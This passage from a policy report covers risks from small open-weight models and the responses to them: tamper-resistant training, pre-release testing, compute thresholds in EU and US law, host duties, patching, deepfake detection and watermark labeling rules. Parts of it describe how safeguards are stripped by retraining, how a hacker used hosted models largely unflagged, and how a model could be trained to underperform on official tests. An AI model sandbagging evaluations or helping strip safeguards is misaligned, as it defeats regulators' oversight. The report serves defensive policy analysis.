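- Persuasion draws on nearly everything people write. Advertisements, essays, sermons and court judgments all contain arguments. The ability to argue coherently and stay on topic, which seemed to explain the larger models' advantage in Hackenburg's single-message study, is also what a good cover letter needs.
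- Voice cloning is a general skill of imitating a speaker, and no set of recordings teaches only the harmful use.

Image generators are a partial exception. Developers can leave sexual images out of the training data, and they have a separate duty to remove pictures of child abuse. Both steps make the original model less able to produce such material. But people have already published tens of thousands of image models adapted to depict real individuals, and similar adaptation may restore abilities the developer tried to exclude.

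### Making models resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards that survive when someone alters the weights, but progress has been poor. The designers of these methods often report that a protected model withstands thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but the protection usually fails within several hundred when other researchers test it. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Casper, one of the leaders of the *Deep Ignorance* study, said in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that it was hard to overstate how limited the progress had been.

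Filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training, which is a large improvement but still not much training in absolute terms. Someone equipped to do a hundred steps could usually do thousands. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The researchers used a collection of questions and documents that had cost its creators more than $200,000 to assemble, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. Material for coding is easier to obtain, because software and reports of its flaws are public.

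Combining defenses helps to some extent, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack they tested. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training, disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Models with this protection failed to answer the biology questions even when given the answer, which filtering alone had not achieved. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subjects, but found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering.

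### Testing before release

Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, the developer has to find serious problems before releasing it. Because users may change the model, realistic testing covers it with its safeguards on, with them removed, and after further training for a harmful purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one frontier open-weight family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported tests of this kind before release. The methods are still immature. Results vary with how the testers retrain the model, and a safeguard that withstands one kind of change can fail against another.

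Outside testers can help if they get access in time. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published an assessment of Kimi K3 by American and British government testers, before Moonshot released the weights. Because the model was still on a hosted service, the agencies could run only some of their tests, which made the overall estimate less certain. They compared Kimi K3 with American hosted models whose outer safeguards were switched off. That is the fair comparison for raw ability, but it doesn't measure how much help a member of the public could get from those hosted models.

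Testing also helps only if the developer is prepared to act on the results. Moonshot noticed a skill rising during training and made a modest change to its data. A developer can also delay the release, publish only a smaller model, or offer the model only as a hosted service.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. Until then, the developer keeps every control in the table above. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and released the weights twelve days later, though it is not clear that safety was the reason for the gap.

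Even a short first stage could catch some problems. Microsoft noticed the misuse of VibeVoice within 11 days, so a hosted trial of that length might have revealed it before anyone had a copy. Longer trials would catch more, but some users will behave well while the provider is watching and wait until the weights are released to misuse the model.

Researchers have proposed releasing only part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs most of the network and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can still cut off access. But the machine has to exchange data with the server for every token, which slows the model and prevents it from working offline. If the hidden part is small, an attacker may be able to reconstruct it. Another idea is to encrypt the model so that it accepts only inputs the developer has approved. Current methods handle networks with tens of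 millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the largest models that fit on a gaming card. These schemes give up some of the privacy and independence that people want from a local model, so they would suit a trial period better than a permanent release.

### Classifiers for people who want them

Some developers now publish classifiers that anyone can add to any model. Mistral, a French AI company, released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size.

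A small classifier is useful to operators who want to limit what their system produces. A school could run a local tutor and block sexual content, and a company could stop its support assistant from giving medical advice. Neither would have to send anyone's messages to an outside service. Hosts of open-weight models could screen their customers' requests in the same way. The classifier's small size matters because it has to share the machine's memory with the main model.

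Add-on classifiers protect people from accidents and from other users of the same system, but not from the person who owns the machine. A scammer or malware author would not install one on their own machine.

### What developers report about safety tests

Developers report very different things about the safety of their open-weight models. The table compares four examples, two of which are or include a small model.

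| Model | Parameters | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 21 billion and 117 billion | Tests after retraining for harmful purposes |
| Code World Model (Meta) | 32 billion | Hacking tests against other open-weight models, without such retraining |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | nearly 3 trillion | Hacking scores with and without the removed training data |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | No published safety framework |

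OpenAI's tests come closest to showing what a determined attacker could do, while Moonshot's tests show most clearly what a safeguard achieved. Neither set of tests can replace the other. Meta's comparison addresses marginal risk instead.

Casper found little consistent information in reports on recent popular open-weight models about which precautions their developers had taken. Developers disclose especially little about training data. Several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material by the time of the *Deep Ignorance* study, but none had specified exactly what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. No comparable survey covers small models specifically. A small model can look too weak to justify expensive tests, especially when its developer has already released a larger one.

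Even a thorough report covers only the version the developer published. People who run small models often download a copy that someone else has quantized, retrained or merged with another model, sometimes after several rounds of changes by people in different countries. The developer has not tested that copy, and whoever altered it last may not have either.

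## Rules based on computing power

The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States apply their strictest requirements to models trained with computing power above very high thresholds. Almost all small models fall below these thresholds, and lowering them enough to cover small models would also cover many harmless ones. Lawmakers chose the thresholds mostly with disasters in mind, so sexual deepfakes, phishing and ordinary fraud are largely left to other laws.

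### Why lawmakers count computing

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It has practical advantages as a legal criterion. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can't test for dangerous abilities until the model exists. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, and the highest levels are so expensive that only a few companies reach them.

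California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year. Training compute does well on the three criteria the agency must consider: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The weakness of a training-compute threshold is that it measures the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Better data and distillation make a small model more capable for the same training compute. Longer reasoning also makes a model more capable, but it happens after training, so the threshold doesn't count it.

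A common formula gives a rough figure for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

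Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 1/13 of the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 1/130 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold used in California and New York. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 50 times as much, which is above the European threshold but below the state threshold. Yet a system built on Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training, was as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

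The formula also gives how much training text a model would need to reach the European threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 208 trillion tokens. One with 40 billion parameters, about the most that fits on a gaming graphics card, would need 42 trillion, or 2.7 times what Llama 3.1 8B received. A developer could therefore bring a small model over the threshold by training it on enough text.

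For mixture-of-experts models, only active parameters count toward training compute. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, so its main training run would have to cover about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It could therefore fall below the threshold too, even though it is far too large for a home computer and only about four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks.

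A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year, then in about two years and four months an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take only as much compute as training Llama 3.1 8B did.

### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission describes this amount of computation as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. Training Llama 3.1 8B took more than seven times as much. Many small language models therefore have some duties under European law.

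Those duties have little to do with misuse. Developers must keep technical documents for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model is free and open-source, only the copyright policy and the summary are required.

De Gregorio pointed out in 2025 that the Act left it unclear which open-weight models could use this exemption. A strict definition of open source would exclude most of them because their developers keep the training data private, while a loose one could let capable and risky models escape scrutiny. The Commission's guidance is closer to the loose definition because it doesn't require developers to release the training data. The weights, architecture and usage information must be public, and the license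 must allow anyone to use, change and share the model for free. A model such as Cohere's Tiny Aya, whose license forbids commercial use, presumably doesn't qualify.

The AI Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended up to July 2026, regulators presume that a model has this status if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attempts at misuse, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source models are not exempt at this level. A developer avoids these duties if it persuades the Commission that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

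The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This makes the European system more flexible than a pure compute rule, but small models would rarely qualify on capability, since even the best ones trail the frontier by months. A small model with an enormous number of users might be more likely to qualify through its impact. The standard also rises as the frontier advances, so a model can avoid designation even if it matches the abilities that led to another model's designation a year earlier. That makes sense only if defenders have used the year to prepare.

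People who adapt someone else's model rarely take on any of these duties. They become its provider only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they mainly have to document the changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Retraining the whole model on 100 million tokens, a lot of text for a hobbyist, takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. The rule therefore exempts the many small businesses that adapt models to their own documents, as well as people who adapt a model for fraud.

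The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

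De Gregorio notes that duties that depend on monitoring or controlling an open-weight model become largely ineffective once the model is public. The duty to test before release therefore matters most.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes any further training the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, so it is unclear whether the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total.

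The law places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize the results when they release a model. Smaller companies that train a frontier model have lighter reporting duties. Releasing weights for others to copy or modify counts as deployment, so open-weight developers above the threshold must report too.

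Most harms from small models would fall outside SB 53 even without the compute threshold, because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI-linked internet crime in 2025 would fall short even if it had all come from one incident. For cyberattacks and fraud, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight, which excludes crimes in which a person directs the model step by step.

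One exclusion in the law, which resembles the marginal-risk test, covers risk from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend a release by pointing out that a rival's foundation model gives the same answers.

Legislators knowingly left smaller models out to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but they wrote into the law that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom had given a similar warning when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He later signed SB 53 with the same 10²⁶ threshold. The first annual review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The review is unlikely to extend the law to small models, because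 the agency's task is to keep it aimed at the frontier and at well-resourced developers.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and revenue limit as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk's comparison of the two laws, developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with New York State. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration had opened by mid-November, when the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

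Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the other two as a law based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The federal government may challenge some state laws in court, because a December 2025 executive order called for action against those it considers most onerous.

### Chip export controls

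US export controls restrict sales of powerful AI chips, rather than models, to certain countries. Puri quotes US officials as citing threats from "both AI training and inference at scale". The controls can slow a foreign laboratory that needs thousands of data-center chips. They do much less to stop someone who needs only one laptop, and they don't stop a criminal in an unrestricted country from buying the fastest chips. The government has changed the rules several times since 2022. Puri found that the rules of 2024 and 2025 restricted none of the MacBook chips he examined.

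In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Like the new state laws, they targeted the strongest models available. An order to withdraw a model would not work once people have downloaded it.

The table shows how each rule would treat a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 8B.

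| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (guideline) | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation and copyright duties, fewer if open-source |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Enforceable since August 2026 | None unless designated |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force | None |
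| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | None |
| US chip export controls | Chip performance and destination | In force, often revised | None on the model itself |

### What lower thresholds would catch

In January 2026, Puri tested whether rules based on computing power could stop harmful uses of small models. He chose documented cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and estimated how much text, imagery and audio it would take to repeat each one. He then measured the computation needed to generate that material with models under 30 billion parameters. Because the details were uncertain, he repeated the calculation with many assumptions and reported a range for each case.

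Nearly all the campaigns could run on hardware that export controls did not restrict. The highest estimates of the computing power some campaigns needed exceeded what a single chip could provide, but most of the work was easy to divide among several chips.

Puri also measured five legitimate jobs, from predicting protein structures to transcribing customer calls, and each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. One biomedical experiment used enough computing power to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

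If a campaign needs an amount of computing C and a legitimate job needs a larger amount J, any limit low enough to stop the campaign also stops the job:

limit < C < J

A limit on access to computing would therefore affect hospitals, laboratories and call centers before it affected the scammer. Puri picked the five jobs partly for their variety, so they don't represent all legitimate use. Someone who asks a local model a few questions a day needs far less computing than any of the five jobs, but a rule that spared only light users would be of little use to the economy.

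To cover Llama 3.1 8B, the EU would have to cut its systemic-risk threshold for training compute at least 13-fold. Every harmless model above the new threshold would then come under the same duties, and large companies could afford the required tests more easily than universities and start-ups. Even the lower threshold would miss many generators of synthetic media. StyleGAN2, whose faces fooled many viewers, has less than half a percent as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B.

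The simulation covers only computing, so it does not show that small models would succeed at the campaigns. Puri expects them to become good enough soon if they aren't already, and the evidence for this is stronger for phishing emails and cloned voices than for hacking. Even if a new campaign matched the volume of an old one, it would still have to reach people to have the same effect.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

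Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly respond to this criticism that the rules were never meant to catch the cases they miss. SB 53 is about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. New abilities that might cause harm on that scale will probably appear first in models trained with the most compute, which only a few rich companies train. Labeling duties and criminal law can deal with a fake nude picture or a cloned voice regardless of the model's size.

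Puri argues that existing rules still miss some risks because harm doesn't always depend on scale. The disinformation campaign he modeled involved only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts, but he says it is thought to have influenced the Brexit referendum. This example is weak because nobody has established that the posts changed the result. His point is stronger for fraud, where one successful call can cost a company millions.

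Puri accepts that restricting computing power would help against mass surveillance and automated drone swarms, where the harm grows with the computing available. Restrictions could also limit how many victims a scammer can talk to at once. But the scammer could start with the conversations most likely to pay, so halving the available computing might cut profits by much less than half.

Rules for the largest models can also help indirectly with small ones. Tests of a frontier model can show what small models may be able to do 6 to 12 months later, or longer for complex tasks. If developers have to publish the results, banks, software maintainers and police can use that time to prepare. This only works if the tests cover the relevant abilities, and developers focused on catastrophes may have little reason to publish results on voice fraud or harassment.

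### Rules based on what a model can do

Many critics of compute thresholds would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly. Regulators would test models for abilities such as deception or writing exploits, then review or restrict those that scored too high. Such a rule could cover a small but dangerous model and exempt a large one that gained little capability from its training. De Gregorio favors controls on particular abilities rather than whole models, and would let regulators relax or tighten compute thresholds when tests show that a model is less or more dangerous than its training compute suggested.

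Puri supports this approach but identifies three problems:

- Good tests require a lot of expertise, which regulators would have to recruit and keep.
- Tests go out of date quickly as models improve.
- A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping the ability.

There are also too many models for a regulator to test more than a small share of them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Puri's comparison covered more than 5,000 open models, or about 140 for each member of that unit, and the Oxford count found almost 35,000 adapted image models. Anyone could also retrain a model after it had passed a test.

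For small models, deciding where to set the limit may be even harder than testing. In the CyberDualEval study, pairs of security experts gave the same risk score to a proof of concept only about half the time. Setting a limit for persuasion is harder still. A rule that covered every model as persuasive as a human writer would have covered a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and so probably most chatbots in use today. A lower limit would cover even more, and a much higher one would miss models that scammers already find good enough.

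Capability tests therefore work better as a second step after compute thresholds than as a replacement for them. Regulators can use compute to find the models most worth testing, and add smaller ones for a specific reason, such as a surprising result or evidence of misuse. The EU's power to designate models already allows this, though it compares models with the frontier, which may be too demanding a standard for small ones. A fixed standard, such as the ability to complete a realistic attack without help, would not rise as the frontier advances.

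### Duties on sites that host models

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, so governments could regulate those sites instead of trying to find every user. A site might have to check the identity of people who upload models, respond to complaints within a fixed time, or look for models with a clearly harmful purpose.

The case for such duties is strongest for the trade in image models adapted to depict real people. These models are often named after their targets, and victims can recognize themselves in the images. Relatively few people supply the models, so a site could remove many of them by closing its most active uploaders' accounts.

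General-purpose models are a much harder case because a site can't tell whether people will use a 27-billion-parameter coding model to repair software or attack it. If sites had to remove every model that someone could misuse, they would lose nearly all the useful ones. Requiring sites to scan every file for harmful abilities would raise the same problems as capability tests, and small sites would be least able to afford it.

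Removal also doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, as Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice showed. People can move to a site in another country or share files directly. Duties on hosts would therefore deter casual users, who take what a search turns up, more than organized criminals. That could still prevent a good deal of harm to schoolchildren, because a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate may not search very hard for a tool.

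### The dispute over limiting release

The most direct way to keep a capability out of private hands is to stop developers from publishing the weights of models that have it. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, considers this "an unwinnable battle". In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he argues that governments should prepare for anyone to be able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks they should spend less effort on strict safeguards and export bans, and more on securing the systems that attackers target.

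Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker had limited skills and made basic mistakes, such as leaving his résumé on a server he used for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Keeping a model on its developer's servers doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop an attack.

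Uren also writes that the hacker could now easily get the same results from Qwen 3.6, running locally. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in only a third of its attempts at the self-replication test, which used an undefended laboratory machine. His forecast about Mythos 5 is closer to coming true for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro already matches Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but it is far too large for a desktop.

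The case for limits is that a developer can't undo a release. Uren shows that capabilities eventually spread, but the timing still matters. During a six-month delay, software companies can find and fix flaws in their software using the stronger models already available to them. The delay helps less if companies don't use the time or if organizations are slow to install the fixes.

Supporters of open weights reply that limits would deprive defenders of tools such as the open-weight models Hugging Face used to respond to its break-in. They also argue that limits would give a few companies and governments more control over who may use advanced AI, and would affect hospitals and researchers who need to keep data on their own machines, most of whom will never misuse a model.

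Another weakness of national limits is that they don't bind developers abroad. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese, and the best American one was nearly three months further behind the frontier. A rule that bound only American developers would not have removed the leading open-weight model. An agreement that included China would do much more, but each country would have to trust the other not to benefit from a secret exception.

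Several options lie between a ban and complete freedom. De Gregorio thinks restrictions should be rare and tied to abilities that tests have demonstrated. He suggests developers could publish most of a model and license the parts most useful for attacks, though he admits this is technically difficult. He also proposes legal protection for developers who test their models properly and disclose what they find. He opposes broad liability for misuse, as in SB 1047, because open-weight developers can't see or control what users do. That objection is weaker for risks that developers could have found before release.

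Limits on release can help only with abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. They come too late for voice cloning and fake sexual images, because capable models are already on private computers. Limits aimed at persuasive text would have to cover almost any model that writes well. Limits could still help with hacking, since small models can't yet do much of what the largest ones can. But a small model can be trained on the outputs of a large open-weight one, and a skilled attacker can rent a server to run the large model. To delay the spread of serious hacking skills, governments would therefore have to start by limiting the release of the largest open-weight models.

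## Defenses that work whatever model was used

A software fix blocks an attack whether a person, a hosted model or a model on a laptop wrote the exploit. A bank can hold a suspicious payment without knowing how the scammer cloned a voice. Defenses like these act on the target, the channel or the offender, so they still work when nobody controls the model. They are strongest against malicious code and payment fraud. Marking AI-generated media is less reliable because it depends on the maker's cooperation. Nothing undoes the harm of a fake sexual image once classmates have seen it.

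### Patching and basic security

Installing a software company's fix for a flaw protects a customer from every exploit for that flaw, but installation can be slow. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, while mass attacks typically became visible within five days. Those figures predate models that can turn a published fix into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

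Automatic updates shorten the delay in installing fixes on phones and browsers. They are harder to use on a hospital scanner or a factory controller, which the owner can't restart at will and whose manufacturer may have stopped issuing fixes. Installing updates immediately is also risky because they can be faulty, so many organizations test them first. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

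Basic security limits the damage when a fix comes late. Offline backups let a ransomware victim recover without paying, and dividing a network into separate parts slows an intruder. Multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, has the best evidence. Meyer and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, which sells such systems, found that multifactor authentication cut the risk of takeover by about 99 percent for business accounts that showed suspicious activity, and by nearly as much for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Some phishing sites can capture the second proof too, but passkeys resist this because they work only on the genuine site.

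The British government reports that organizations with the five controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organizations are more likely to join the scheme, so the controls probably account for only part of the difference.

### The capability lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag between hosted and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the strongest hosted models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. If L is the lag and D is the time defenders need, then an organization that is too slow remains exposed for:

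exposed time = D − L

Suppose the lag is six months. A software company takes one month to find its flaws with a frontier model and two more to write the fixes. A customer who then takes five months to install them is exposed for two months, while one who takes two weeks finishes two and a half months early. Both customers have more time if the attacker is limited to consumer hardware and has to wait longer, but not if the attacker rents a server.

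Defenders can have less time than the full lag, because the lag starts when a frontier model gains an ability, and developers sometimes give only a few partners access at first. AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Preparation time also helps mainly with flaws that already exist. New software brings new flaws, and once a fix is published, defenders may have only days to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. In those cases, how quickly defenders install the fix matters more than the capability lag.

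Schools, small town councils and volunteers who maintain widely used programs often can't hire people to use the time well, as a bank can. Puri cites surveys in which organizations struggled with AI threats because they lacked money, expertise or any requirement to act. He argues that regulation could at least clarify which protections firms need, though it would add costs and might slow innovation.

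Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to invest in basic security and AI-enhanced defenses. Uren reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a similar call in June 2026. Advice does little for organizations with no one to carry it out, and they gain more when someone else does the work, such as a cloud company that updates its customers' software. Uren also describes an OpenAI program, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, to help secure open-source software.

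### AI-assisted defense

Defenders can use AI to search their own code, write fixes and watch their networks for intruders. Their advantages over attackers include full access to that code and to their own systems. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

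After a search for flaws, someone has to sort the real problems from the false alarms, so a maintainer with no spare time may be worse off after receiving hundreds of AI-written reports. Automated repair helps, but a bad repair can break a program that other software depends on.

Puri expects defensive AI to work better in some areas than others. He sees promise in models that fix vulnerabilities or detect cloned voices, but warns that many firms couldn't afford to use them. Small models could lower that cost.

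### Automated detection of synthetic media

A media detector is a model trained on examples of real and synthetic media to tell them apart. It learns the traces that particular generators leave, such as unnatural textures in an image or gaps in the frequencies of a voice. A new generator may leave different traces, and compression by a messaging app can erase the ones the detector learned.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower on video, 48 percent lower on audio and 45 percent lower on images than they had on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but not as well as the paper's estimate for human forensic analysts. People who run generators at home can choose from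 thousands of adapted versions, many of which no detector has been trained on.

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real videos. The table shows its results for 10,000 videos.

| Share of fakes | Fakes flagged | Real videos flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 | 495 | 15 percent |
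| 50 percent | 4,500 | 250 | 95 percent |

A social network that removed every flagged video in the first case would mostly delete real ones. It could use the detector to choose videos for human review instead.

### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself, which software can detect but people usually can't. A signed provenance record is information attached to the file about who or what made the content and when. Its cryptographic signature stops matching if someone changes the record. The record can hold more information than a watermark, but a screenshot doesn't include it, whereas a watermark may survive.

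Text has less room for a hidden pattern. In one well-known watermarking method, the software uses a secret key to favor about half of the possible tokens at each position. Ordinary text contains about 50 percent favored tokens, and watermarked text contains more. Ordinary text would reach 130 favored tokens out of 200 less than once in 10,000 tries, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for that count. The same proportion in a 40-token message is 26 favored tokens, which ordinary text would reach about once in 25 tries, so short messages are hard to watermark reliably.

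A missing mark doesn't show whether a picture is real or generated. The picture may have come from an older camera, passed through a website that removed its record, or been made by a generator that never added one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes the bill's author warning that visible labels imply that everything unlabeled is authentic. He also noted that some marks don't survive file compression or added noise, and that people can forge them. A forged mark could make a genuine recording look fake.

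Marking depends on the cooperation of whoever makes the content, and a scammer has no reason to cooperate. Software often adds the mark in a separate step after the model generates the image or sound, so people running a model on their own machines can choose software that skips it. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the EU's code of practice suggested that developers of open-weight models could build the mark into the weights during training. Output from an unaltered model would then be marked automatically. But further training may weaken the mark, and models already in circulation don't have one.

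Marking genuine recordings avoids part of this problem. A news photographer, for example, wants viewers to trust her pictures, so she has a reason to keep the mark intact. A valid signature from her camera is useful evidence even if forgers never mark their fakes.

### Labeling law in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must tell users when they are talking to a chatbot and add machine-readable marks to generated content. Anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes must label them, unless the use is purely personal. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

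According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Content made before 2 August doesn't need marks or deepfake labels.

The code is voluntary. The Commission and the EU's AI Board judged it adequate in July, so signing it gives companies a recognized way to show compliance, though not conclusive proof of it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the code calls for signed, time-stamped records and for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. IPTC, a news-industry standards body, says signatories must also keep existing metadata marks where technically feasible and forbid users to strip metadata from AI-generated content.

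According to the European Commission, 266 organizations had signed by 18 November, including 103 that signed the part for providers. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image generators. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list.

The rules have a large gap for local models. Reed Smith notes that the Commission's final guidelines cover complete open-source AI systems but not open-source components, including a model on its own. A developer who publishes only a model's weights may therefore have no duty to mark its output. The guidelines also exempt source code, translations and short outputs from marking, so malicious code needs no mark and many phishing emails are too short to need one.

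### Labeling law in California

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. At first it covered only companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users. On 30 September, a new law, SB 1000, removed that threshold with immediate effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can access in California, with a few exemptions, such as one for assistive technology that lasts until 2029.

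Providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool for checking the mark, although SB 1000 lets them direct users to another party's tool. SB 1000 also dropped an earlier requirement to offer a visible label. The Act doesn't apply to text, according to National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026), so it doesn't cover persuasive posts or phishing emails.

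California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extends the system to other parts of the channel:

- From 1 January 2027, sites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marks.
- From the same date, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance records and show users what they find.
- Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must add a record to recordings by default, where technically feasible.

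The rule for download sites could affect small open-weight media models more than any other labeling rule because it has no minimum size, but a site breaks it only by acting knowingly. SB 1000 also requires a mark that is permanent or extraordinarily hard to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Such a mark is difficult to achieve when the user controls the model and its software, and the law is unclear about how much the feasibility clause excuses.

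Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation, TechInformed reports. A hobbyist who left a noncompliant image model online for 30 days could in principle owe $150,000, but a criminal abroad would probably never pay. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks has 72 hours to act, but it has no duty to look for such changes.

In September 2026, California also banned the deletion of digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The ban lets authorities act against people who remove watermarks, but only if they can find those people.

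### Control at the point of distribution

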